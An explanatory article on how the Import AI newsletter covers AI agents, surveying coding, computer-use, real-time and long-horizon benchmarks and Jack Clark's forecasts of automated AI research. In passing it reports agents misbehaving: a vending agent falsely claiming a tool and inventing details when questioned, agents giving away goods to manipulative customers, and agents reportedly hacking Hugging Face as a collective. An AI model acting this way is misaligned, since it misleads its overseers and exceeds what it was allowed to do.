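# How the Import AI newsletter covers AI agents and computer use

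## What is Import AI, and what does it mean by an AI agent?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark summarises new papers and gives his opinion on what they mean. The Newsletter Directory's entry *Import AI* lists 2016 as the newsletter's first year, and by late November 2026 Clark had reached issue 482. The newsletter regularly covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions and responding to their results, rather than giving one answer.

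### The author and the readers

Before working in AI, Clark was a journalist who covered distributed systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, according to the newsletter's page. The newsletter began shortly before he left for OpenAI in 2016. In an early issue, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI as Strategy and Communications Director and would keep writing in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's Policy Director. Clark (2026) recalls in *Import AI 477* that he co-founded Anthropic a few years after leaving journalism.

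Clark is now Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit, though *About*, the biography on his personal site, still lists him as Head of Policy. *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (Ekpotu, 2026) dates the change to 11 March 2026, when the company launched the Anthropic Institute. Clark leads the institute, which Anthropic says employs machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists to study the effects of advanced AI.

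Anthropic sells agents such as Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which handles more general computer work, so Clark often writes about a market in which his company competes. In *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, Lake (2026) puts Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing, with 80% of his equity pledged to charity. Clark has long told readers that he both works in AI and writes about it. In spring 2023, he noted in *Import AI 320* that he wrote about AI timelines while working at "a place that influences AI timelines". In October 2026, he described himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people behind them.

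The newsletter's stated aim is to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to a large number of people. Its weekly readership has grown from 70,000 in the older biography to more than 100,000 in *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Most of the newsletter is free, and paying subscribers can comment and get some essays early. It is only roughly weekly. In the 179 weeks from issue 329, on 15 May 2023, to issue 477, on 19 October 2026, Clark published 148 more issues, or about five every six weeks.

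### How Clark builds an issue

*Import AI 480*, from November 2026, is a typical issue. In it, Clark covers a startup's proof of a conjecture in quantum computing, a sensor glove from Meta, a 2016 NASA paper about building industry on the Moon, and an attempt to train one model across two data centres about 9,000 miles apart. Each item has a headline, a one-line teaser, and a summary that mixes Clark's paraphrase with passages from the source. Most items end with a paragraph headed "Why this matters" and a link to the original.

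Some issues instead open with a longer essay headed "Import A-Idea". In the one in *Import AI 441*, from January 2026, Clark described a few days of working with his own agents. Issue 477 opened with the text of a speech he gave to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok.

Issues usually end with a short science fiction story, which Clark puts under the heading "Tech Tales". In issue 480, a machine therapist sees its clients as shapes that it can sculpt. Several stories are written as documents, so anyone searching the archive could mistake them for real ones. The story in issue 441 reads like an internal memo from an AI laboratory about a dangerous model, and only the dateline, "Estimated to be from 2029", and the list of inspirations at the end show that it is fiction.

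### Telling a finding from an opinion

Import AI mixes reporting and opinion closely, and a short item in issue 479, from early November 2026, is good practice for telling them apart. The item covers Realtime-Bench, a benchmark for tasks in which an action fails if it comes too late. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, NVIDIA and several other institutions built this one from 30 tasks on websites and 20 in games.

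The researchers tested models in two settings. In the "wall clock" setting, the website or game keeps running while the model works out what to do, as it would in real life. In the "paused clock" setting, it pauses while the model works. The researchers found that the best pass rate on the wall clock was 36%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the clock paused, models that reason at length came closer to 70% or even 80%. This suggests that much of the failure comes from slowness rather than an inability to do the task.

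Under "Why this matters", Clark then calls the benchmark "an effective proxy for where AI agents will break". This is his judgement, and it goes further than the results. They show that current models miss short deadlines in fifty games and web tasks, but not whether this predicts where agents will fail in ordinary work, much of which has no deadline measured in seconds. The headline and teaser are also Clark's. In the teaser, he writes that AI systems will not play games or bid in online auctions for people for "a while", but the results he reports cover models at one point in time and contain no forecast.

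The label "Why this matters" usually marks Clark's own opinion, but not always. In issue 480, the paragraph under that label about training across distant data centres consists entirely of a startup's own words. Clark also gives opinions outside that section. In issue 329, he summarises a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to build systems that only advise people and never act on their own. In the middle of the item, under the words "One problem", Clark objects that nobody knows how to stop others from building agents that make money or win wars. Quotation marks and attributions are a more reliable guide. A sentence that has neither and makes a prediction or a value judgement is almost always Clark's own view.

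### What the word "agent" covers

Bengio based his proposal on the distinction between systems that answer questions and systems that receive a goal and act on the world to reach it. He worried that the second kind might develop subgoals that people do not want.

In 2023, papers in the newsletter used "agent" more loosely than Bengio does. The "embodied agent" in issue 320 is a robot controlled partly by a Google language model. In issue 329, a few paragraphs below Bengio's argument, another group of researchers uses "AI agents" to mean a chat model that replies to users' queries, which is not an agent by Bengio's standard. By January 2026, Clark had settled on one meaning. The agents in his essay are programs that read thousands of papers and write reports without his supervision after he sets them a task.

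Applied Data Science with Python's *Lecture 24* (2025) makes the same distinction between an ordinary language model, which typically produces its output in a single pass, and an agent, which works in a continuous loop of observing, reasoning, planning and acting. Realtime-Bench gives the example of an agent that buys a ticket. If sales open at ten o'clock and the agent uses an ordinary web browser, the loop runs roughly as follows.

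1. A program around the model takes a picture of the browser window. It passes the picture to the model together with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model reads the picture. The sale has not opened and the "buy" button is grey. The model produces a short piece of text that names one action, such as waiting two seconds or clicking at a certain point on the screen.
3. The surrounding program carries out the action. The model cannot move a mouse, since all it produces is text.
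4. The program takes a new picture and passes it back. The model now has the result in front of it, perhaps a seat in the basket, an error message or a notice that the show has sold out, and it chooses the next action accordingly.

The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit on time or steps. A chatbot given the same request could only explain how to buy a ticket. The example also shows why real-time tasks are hard for agents. The picture from step 1 is already old when the click happens in step 3, so the model has to estimate whether the seats shown are still for sale, cut its reasoning short when time is running out, and choose whether to wait or buy.

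The surrounding program, called the scaffold or, by some researchers, the harness, gives a model its tools, its memory and the loop of action and feedback. UC San Diego's *Agents Assignment*, a programming exercise from spring 2026, describes the division of labour in the same way, treating the model's output as a request that the surrounding system executes.

Buying the ticket through a browser is an example of computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or a phone through its touchscreen. This works with almost any software designed for people, but the agent has to interpret an image of the screen correctly at every step. In tool use, which is more direct, the model calls outside software, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, while it works. If the ticket seller offered a programming interface, the agent could send it a request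 instead of navigating the website.

Clark's essay in issue 441 gives an example of this second kind of work. He asked Claude Cowork to collect the newsletter's whole archive and make it searchable. In less than an hour, the agent mapped and copied the site, downloaded the software it needed, converted the text into a form searchable by meaning, and built a window for typing queries. Clark had tried for several years to get Claude to do this. He writes that the individual skills existed a year earlier, but the model could not chain them together.

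Tools can reach beyond software. In November 2026, Clark described two examples in *Import AI 482* and the issue before it. A startup called Petrichor wants AI models to order biology experiments from its laboratory much as they now call a web search, and a benchmark gives each agent a wallet with $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power and data.

Because the scaffold does so much, a test score measures the model and scaffold together, and a ranking that names only the models is incomplete. In Issue 482, Chinese researchers had models speed up small programs that run on Huawei's Ascend chips, using three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Claude Code gave the best absolute scores. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 did well in it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did well in Codex.

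Long tasks take more turns through the loop, which gives an agent more chances to go wrong. This is one reason researchers compare agents by time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%.

### The agent coverage since 2023

Import AI is Clark's personal selection of items, not a systematic survey that sets criteria in advance and collects every study that meets them. He promises only to document "the frontier of AI research", and his choices follow his interests. Issue 479, for example, has a long item on weapons in space, based on a US Defense Intelligence Agency report that he says he read to relax. Some items, such as the one on Petrichor, are based on a company's own announcement, without a paper. A run of items about agents is good evidence that Clark thought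 agents were important at the time, but poor evidence of how agents typically performed, because someone covering the frontier will tend to pick striking results. Clark does print low scores too, as he did with Realtime-Bench.

With that in mind, these are the main turns in the coverage:

- 15 May 2023, issue 329: Bengio's case for not building agents.
- Late 2023 and 2024: tests of agents on repairing software (SWE-bench) and operating a desktop computer (OSWorld).
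- 8 September 2025, issue 428: Clark covers agents for Jupyter notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code.
- 19 January 2026, issue 441: Clark's essay on delegating research to his own agents.
- 2 February 2026: Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, turns to Moltbook, a social network for agents.
- Spring 2026, issues 453 and 454: Clark covers ways of breaking agents, then the automation of alignment research.
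- 31 August 2026: Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, responds to hundreds of OpenAI agents that acted as a collective and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.
- 19 October 2026, issue 477: Clark tells the International Monetary Fund that the singularity has begun.
- November 2026, issue 481: agents that spend money to build better models.
- November 2026, issue 482, the newest in the archive on 24 November: agents that design laboratory experiments and state how uncertain their results are.

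## How did Import AI report on agents that write software and operate computers?

In 2023 and 2024, Import AI covered agents mainly through new benchmarks, and Clark used them to guess how people would work with AI once the scores rose. Scores have since risen a lot, but researchers have also changed the tests, so old and new scores often measure different things.

### Repairing software

In *Import AI 344* (October 2023), Clark covered SWE-bench, a benchmark from Princeton University and the University of Chicago. It has 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature.

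The model receives the issue and the project's code and has to write a patch, meaning a set of edits to the code. The researchers apply the patch and run the tests for that problem. The patch can differ considerably from the human programmer's fix, as long as the tests pass.

The researchers used two methods to choose which files the models saw. In the first, a search program picked files that shared words with the issue. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems, ChatGPT solved 0.20% and GPT-4 solved none. In the second, the researchers provided exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and Claude 2 solved 4.8% and GPT-4 solved 1.74%. The second method makes the task easier than real work, because finding the faulty file is often a large part of the job.

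Clark, whose company makes Claude 2, cautioned against reading too much into the model's lead. Claude 2 could take in about three times as much text as GPT-4, and the researchers had tested GPT-4 on only a quarter of the problems.

Clark called the results "reassuringly hard", and he wrote in the headline that fully automated software engineers were "going to take a while". If a model scored much higher, "perhaps 90%", he could imagine "entirely automating some chunk of work", with models reviewing code and answering requests without a human.

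Models passed 90% in less than three years, though on a different version of the test. The table below combines Clark's figures with later ones from AiNews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* and from R&D World (2026), which took its numbers from the developers' own documents.

| Date | Version of the test | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, files found by search | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
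| October 2023 | SWE-bench, correct files supplied | Claude 2 | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.2 | 80% |
| December 2025 | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 55.6% |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from the original SWE-bench that human programmers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-bench Pro is a harder collection in several programming languages. GPT-5.2 scored 24 points lower on Pro than on Verified, so a score means little without the name of the version.

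Scores on both Verified and Pro rose substantially in the six months to June 2026. Scores within each version are only roughly comparable, because each company runs the test with its own scaffold. Claude 2's 1.96% and Mythos 5's 95.5% are not comparable, because the problems and the procedure differ. A modern agent can search the project, run the tests and revise its patch.

The 95.5% score appears to meet Clark's threshold. However, SWE-bench only measures whether a model can fix a problem that someone has already described and written tests for. It does not test code review, one of the two jobs in his guess.

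Developers now report results on other coding tests. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, omits SWE-bench from its coding results and includes newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 1.1. Differences between test versions are again making scores hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 in OpenAI's table, but 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026.

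### Operating a desktop computer

In *Import AI 369* (April 2024), Clark covered OSWorld, a test of whether a model can use an ordinary desktop computer. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Carnegie Mellon University, Salesforce and the University of Waterloo wrote 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. In one task, the agent has to extract the subtitles from a video and save them as a file. In another, it has to colour the weekends in a calendar red. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right state.

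On the OSWorld benchmark, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model, GPT-4V, completed 12.24%. The benchmark's page gives the same figures and adds that testers can leave out eight tasks that involve Google Drive, which is why some later results cover 361 tasks.

Clark described the test as "incredibly hard, even for humans". But according to a later review by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, the median task took people about two minutes, and most tasks need fewer than ten clicks or keyboard entries. Epoch AI assumes that people failed because of unclear instructions, low motivation and broken tasks, as well as real difficulty. In one task, the user asks for "the first textbox" on a slide to be aligned, without saying whether the box should move or only the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could fairly answer it.

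The best scores are now far higher. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the revised test, lists an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. That agent can run code as well as use the screen, while Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% using the screen alone. Each score comes from a single run.

These scores are above the 72.36% that people scored, but people were tested on the 2024 version of the tasks. The OSWorld team rewrote most of the instructions and scoring scripts in July 2025 and has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously faulty, so the benchmark may not measure much above 90%.

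Epoch AI's other main finding is that many OSWorld tasks require little or no use of the mouse and screen. About 15% need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands, and agents can do much of another 30% with short programs. For example, an agent asked to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet can write a script and barely touch the application. Clark's item contains an early sign of this, the researchers' finding that models already beat people on a few tasks that typed commands can solve, such as forcing a program to close. A rising OSWorld score may therefore come from better programming as well as better use of the mouse and screen. Epoch AI concludes that a near-perfect score would show that a model can handle simple, realistic tasks in common open-source applications.

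In June 2026, XLANG Lab, the same research group at the University of Hong Kong, published a much longer test called *OSWorld 2.0*. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the correct amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a new email that arrives partway through and changes the task. It also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, and ask about it.

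Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the older test. On OSWorld 2.0, it fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so small error rates add up quickly. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 97% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 44% of its tasks.

XLANG Lab found that the agents could mostly handle clicking and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. Some tasks that people find easy were hard for agents, so how long a task takes a person only partly predicts how hard it is for an agent.

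Newer models have higher partial scores. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes a task, on the tasks that work without internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead at 77.9%. The two scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI notes that Anthropic's document for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. Epoch AI reports the share of tasks finished instead of partial scores, and that share matters most to someone who wants to hand over a whole job.

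### "Always on" and "middleware"

OSWorld led Clark to imagine AI systems that are "always on", waiting in the background to help with any task. He wrote that they might "ultimately perhaps" become the main way people interact with computers, and compared this to the way windows and icons had mostly replaced typed commands.

By October 2024 Clark was more definite, writing in *Import AI 389* that "in a few years" AI systems would be "middleware between you and any and all computers", turning a person's intentions into actions. He headed the passage "computer use is the frontier".

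Import AI covered DistRL, a system for training agents to use phones, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the University of Cambridge, University College London and the company Powersense. DistRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. The agent attempts tasks on many Android devices at the same time, and each device records what was on the screen, what the agent did and how the attempt turned out. A central server with specialised chips uses these records to improve the model while the devices keep collecting more.

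This division of labour is useful because apps respond slowly, and the server's expensive chips would often stand idle if it had to wait for each tap to take effect. The drawback is that some records come from a slightly older version of the model than the one in training. The phones in DistRL only supply experience, and Clark warned readers not to confuse this with distributed training, in which several sites share the work of training one model.

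Clark thought the method was "not particularly special" and gave no success rates for it. He was interested because Huawei appeared to be leading the project, which he took as a sign of the company's ambitions. The item gives little support for his forecast about "any and all computers". The issue also does not mention that Anthropic, Clark's company, had released its own computer-use feature for Claude the week before.

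Part of the forecast has come true. XLANG Lab lists Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as agents that already browse the web, manage files and operate desktop applications for their users. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised phone agents can complete nearly all of the simpler, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, an established test. Researchers have since built MobileWorld, whose 201 tasks take about 28 steps on average and often involve several apps.

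The "always on" part is harder to check because most of these tests begin when a user gives an instruction. The closest evidence comes from the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in which a relevant message arrives while the agent is working. Missing these messages was a common failure, and an assistant that waits in the background would have to notice them reliably.

### Watching agents in Minecraft

Issue 389 also has an item on people who test models in the block-building game Minecraft. At first the testers checked only whether a model could follow basic instructions. Once the best models could, the testers moved on to stranger requests, such as asking a model to build something that expressed its personality. One tester compared two versions of Claude on a Minecraft server and found that Opus often neglected the game because it was role-playing in the chat, while Sonnet focused intently on any goal it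 received.

Clark called this a "vibe check" and said it was not a well-designed scientific test. Nobody controls the conditions, and one memorable session may not be typical. He still thought it was useful, because Minecraft might be one of the only easy ways to see what an agent does over many steps. A SWE-bench score does not show whether an agent lost track of its task halfway through. XLANG Lab later did something similar more systematically, by reading the records of its agents' attempts to find where they went wrong.

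### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold

In the first SWE-bench test, the models received some files and returned a patch. They had no scaffold that let them open another file, run the program or try again after an error. The low 2023 scores therefore measured what a model could do in one attempt, and the same model might have done better as an agent.

The OSWorld results show how much difference a scaffold can make. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 23.0% alone with a limit of 100 steps. In a scaffold called Agent S2.5, with the same limit and no ability to run code, it scored 56.0%. The step limit matters too, as o3 alone scored only 9.1% with a limit of 15.

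A step limit can determine which model looks better. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% after 150 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3%. After 500 steps they were almost level, at 49.5% and 49.1%. Part of the early gap probably arose because the set-up let GPT-5.5 send several actions at once. Tests also differ in the tools they give agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent typed commands as well as the mouse and keyboard on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the main official results mostly rely on the screen.

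The test on Huawei chips in issue 482 gives a more direct comparison because it ran the same models in different scaffolds. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 80 attempts to speed up each of 17 programs. GPT-5.6 produced correct code for every program in all three scaffolds. On average, its programs ran about 1.69 times as fast as the originals when it worked in OpenAI's Codex, but only 1.05 times as fast when it worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. A much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba achieved about the same speedup in Codex as GPT-5.6 did in Claude Code.

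GLM-5.3 did well in Claude Code, but in Codex it produced correct code for only 10 of the 17 programs and submitted nothing for five of the others. GPT-5.6 would have looked weak in a test that used only Claude Code, and GLM-5.3 unreliable in one that used only Codex.

The paper also corrects two details in the newsletter. Clark wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "more token hungry" than GPT-5.6, meaning that it processed more text to get its results. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse when the models ran in the scaffolds that suited them best, with Opus 5 using about 82 million tokens per program and GPT-5.6 about 140 million. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra, which scores about 12 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, so Opus 5 took first place over one of OpenAI's weaker versions.

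The study covers only the easiest 17 of the benchmark's 48 programs, with one recorded run for each, so small differences between the pairings may be due to chance. The gap between 1.69 and 1.05 is hard to explain that way. For choosing an agent, the most useful score comes from the model and scaffold that will be used together. Testing whether models have improved requires results with the same scaffold, tools and step limit, though a fixed scaffold may suit one model better than another.

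### Acting before time runs out

Most of these benchmarks let an agent think for as long as it likes between actions. Realtime-Bench, from issue 479, does not.

Clark's figures of 36% in real time and roughly 70% to 80% with the clock paused are measured differently. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 36% is the share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed on all three of its attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was 44%. The fairest comparison is between the same model's results in both settings, and it shows a steeper drop than Clark's figures suggest. Claude Opus 5 fell from 70% with the clock paused to 14% in real time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%.

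Tang and colleagues also tested whether slow servers caused the low real-time scores. They used a simulated clock that moved forward one second for every 64 tokens the model produced, regardless of server speed. Opus 5 scored 30% and Gemini 34%, better than in real time but less than half their paused scores. Faster servers would help, but the models also have to learn when to stop thinking. In one board game with ten seconds for each move, Gemini spent 12.5 seconds checking the coordinates of its first move and ran out of time.

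Making the models think less does not help all of them. On the simulated clock, Opus 5 scored 44% with low reasoning effort and 30% with high, but Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36% when it reasoned more. An AI judge reviewed 2,326 failed attempts and attributed 41% to timing problems. Most of the rest were unfinished attempts or mistakes in operating the interface.

Clark left out the results for people, which complicate his headline that language models are "very bad at low-latency tasks". Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people to try the same tasks. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 32%. On the web tasks, which include a live auction, people succeeded 7% of the time and Astra 52%. Over all 50 tasks, this works out to about 33% for people, compared with Astra's 44%.

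The researchers think people lost time reading detailed instructions and learning unfamiliar rules, so someone who used these websites every day would probably do better. Even so, the results support Clark's warning much more strongly for fast games than for online auctions, the other example in his teaser.

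## How did it cover long tasks and AI systems that do AI research?

Since spring 2025, Clark has used METR's time horizon to argue that agents are taking on longer tasks. In May 2026 he used it as part of his argument that an AI system will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Timing people, then testing agents

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR calculates in three steps.

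1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Some tasks have only an estimated time. The first set had 170 tasks, from single steps that take a second to machine learning problems that take eight hours.
2. Agents attempt the same tasks. METR now gives each agent six tries at every task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people need, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

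The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If a person needs time t, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log₂ t)))

METR fits a and b to the agent's results, and the agent's chance of success is 50% when a = b log₂ t. The researchers found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.6. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

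In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would grow to two hours by October 2025, four by May 2026 and eight by December 2026.

Progress was faster than that. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, while the seven-month trend would have given about three. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong forum post about METR's revised task set, estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The test was therefore running short of hard tasks seven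 months before the December date in the example.

### Limits of the measure

METR says a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though it is easily mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR times start without background knowledge, like new hires, so someone who knows the project might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

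A model's chance of success on an individual task at its 50% horizon can be well above or below 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors set out further limits in a note for METR. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for computer use through the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. Some jobs are only worth handing to an agent if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Most of METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

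A finding from OpenAI challenges the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, and METR's author could not explain the result. The LessWrong post questions whether the recent pace of growth will last. It attributes that pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

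### How Clark used METR's graph

Clark first covered the study in issue 405, in spring 2025. He reported the main figures accurately, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. He also repeated METR's projection that agents would handle tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, by 2030 or sooner.

Under "Why this matters", he went further and wrote that the time people can trust agents to work alone was growing very quickly. This is close to the reading that METR rejects, and a 50% success rate is a weak basis for trust. He was more convincing when he wrote that few people do tasks that need a coherent set of actions over hundreds of hours, and that they usually break such projects into smaller pieces. An agent with a horizon of tens of hours could attempt many of those pieces. But its horizon doesn't show whether it could combine them, because long projects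 usually involve other people and METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with a human.

In the next issue, Clark cited the study as a reason to think AI research could be automated. He added that AI research takes place in software, where experiments run quickly and many can run at once. He limited the claim mainly to progress along lines researchers already follow.

In issue 441, in January 2026, Clark compared METR's graph to the ImageNet result of 2012, when a neural network from Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the modern AI boom. He wrote that he and his colleagues saw "the same massive future" in both, which shows how seriously people inside Anthropic took the graph. The two are quite different as evidence, because ImageNet scored every system on the same labelled pictures, while METR's time horizons also depend on human timings and a fitted curve.

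In issue 448, Clark covered a forecast that had gone out of date within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the January forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and raised the figure to more than 100 hours. METR's tasks as of May could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not confirm either number. Cotra had already wondered whether the concept of a horizon would start to break down for work that takes a person several weeks.

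### Running a vending machine

METR's measure concerns difficulty, but agents can also fail over a long run of easy decisions. Clark had covered a test of this in issue 402, a few weeks before the METR item. In Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Another model writes the suppliers' replies to its emails. Each run lasts 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the agent's cash and unsold stock at the end.

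The agent can read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, according to The Decoder, so it has a notepad and two databases to store information it will need later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,217.93 on average, o3-mini with $906.86 and a human with $844.05. The human's average and minimum are the same, which suggests a single run. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, Sonnet decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept leaving its account. In another, o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages typing the commands as ordinary text.

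In the headline, Clark asked whether a superintelligence could run the business and answered "No". He thought agents needed longer context windows, better use of external memory, and a way to notice when they were stuck in a loop.

Later tests with real machines showed a different problem, poor judgement. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Clark returned to the subject in issue 427 (1 September 2025), which had "vending machine safety" in its title. Four days earlier, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* had described seven real machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

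The agents' main fault was being too accommodating to customers. One offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new $50,000 credit. The same promotion included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent cancelled orders only after a customer asked whether the promotion made financial sense and the agent consulted Andon Labs. Another agent, running on GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon basket and made up technical details when staff questioned it.

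A longer memory might not have prevented the $1 car. But the setting was unusually hostile, because the machines stood in the offices of AI and technology companies, where people tried to fool them several times a day. Andon Labs saw no agent resist maintenance or shutdown.

Vending-Bench remains unusually long for a benchmark. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) put the second version at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on a slide in the talk.

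### The forecast in issue 455

In *Import AI 455* on 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) estimated a "60%+" chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two.

He describes the event in two ways. He writes at the start of the essay about a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end about a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Training a successor is narrower than building one, which could include deciding what kind of model to make and inventing new methods. Both descriptions are about what a system can do, so a company could have such a system and still keep people in charge of its research. Outsiders might then find it hard to tell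 whether the forecast had come true.

Clark calls his evidence a "mosaic" of individual benchmarks. Besides SWE-bench and METR's time horizons, the main ones with scores over time are listed below. The first PostTrainBench score comes from issue 449.

| Task | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
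| Entering machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Improving small models by further training (PostTrainBench) | 9.9%, September 2025 | 25–28%, April 2026 |
| Speeding up a program that trains a small language model (Anthropic's own test) | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

Clark argues that most progress in AI comes from engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. He says the benchmarks show that agents can do many parts of this work, and that longer time horizons and agents that manage other agents let them combine those parts. The rest of the work depends on occasional new ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Clark thinks AI could improve itself without many such ideas, though more slowly, and he prefers 2028 to 2027 because he thinks some creativity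 is needed.

In May, Clark's evidence of AI creativity was weak. It included a project in which mathematicians used a Google system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. This part of the case has since become stronger. By issue 482, in November, he was writing about "the machine math papers that have proliferated this year".

The benchmarks are weaker evidence that AI can do the whole job. Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. That works if the flaws are unrelated, but these tests share a flaw, since they all set a clear goal and score the result automatically. According to METR's January note, companies can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so scores on such tasks tend to overstate performance in real work.

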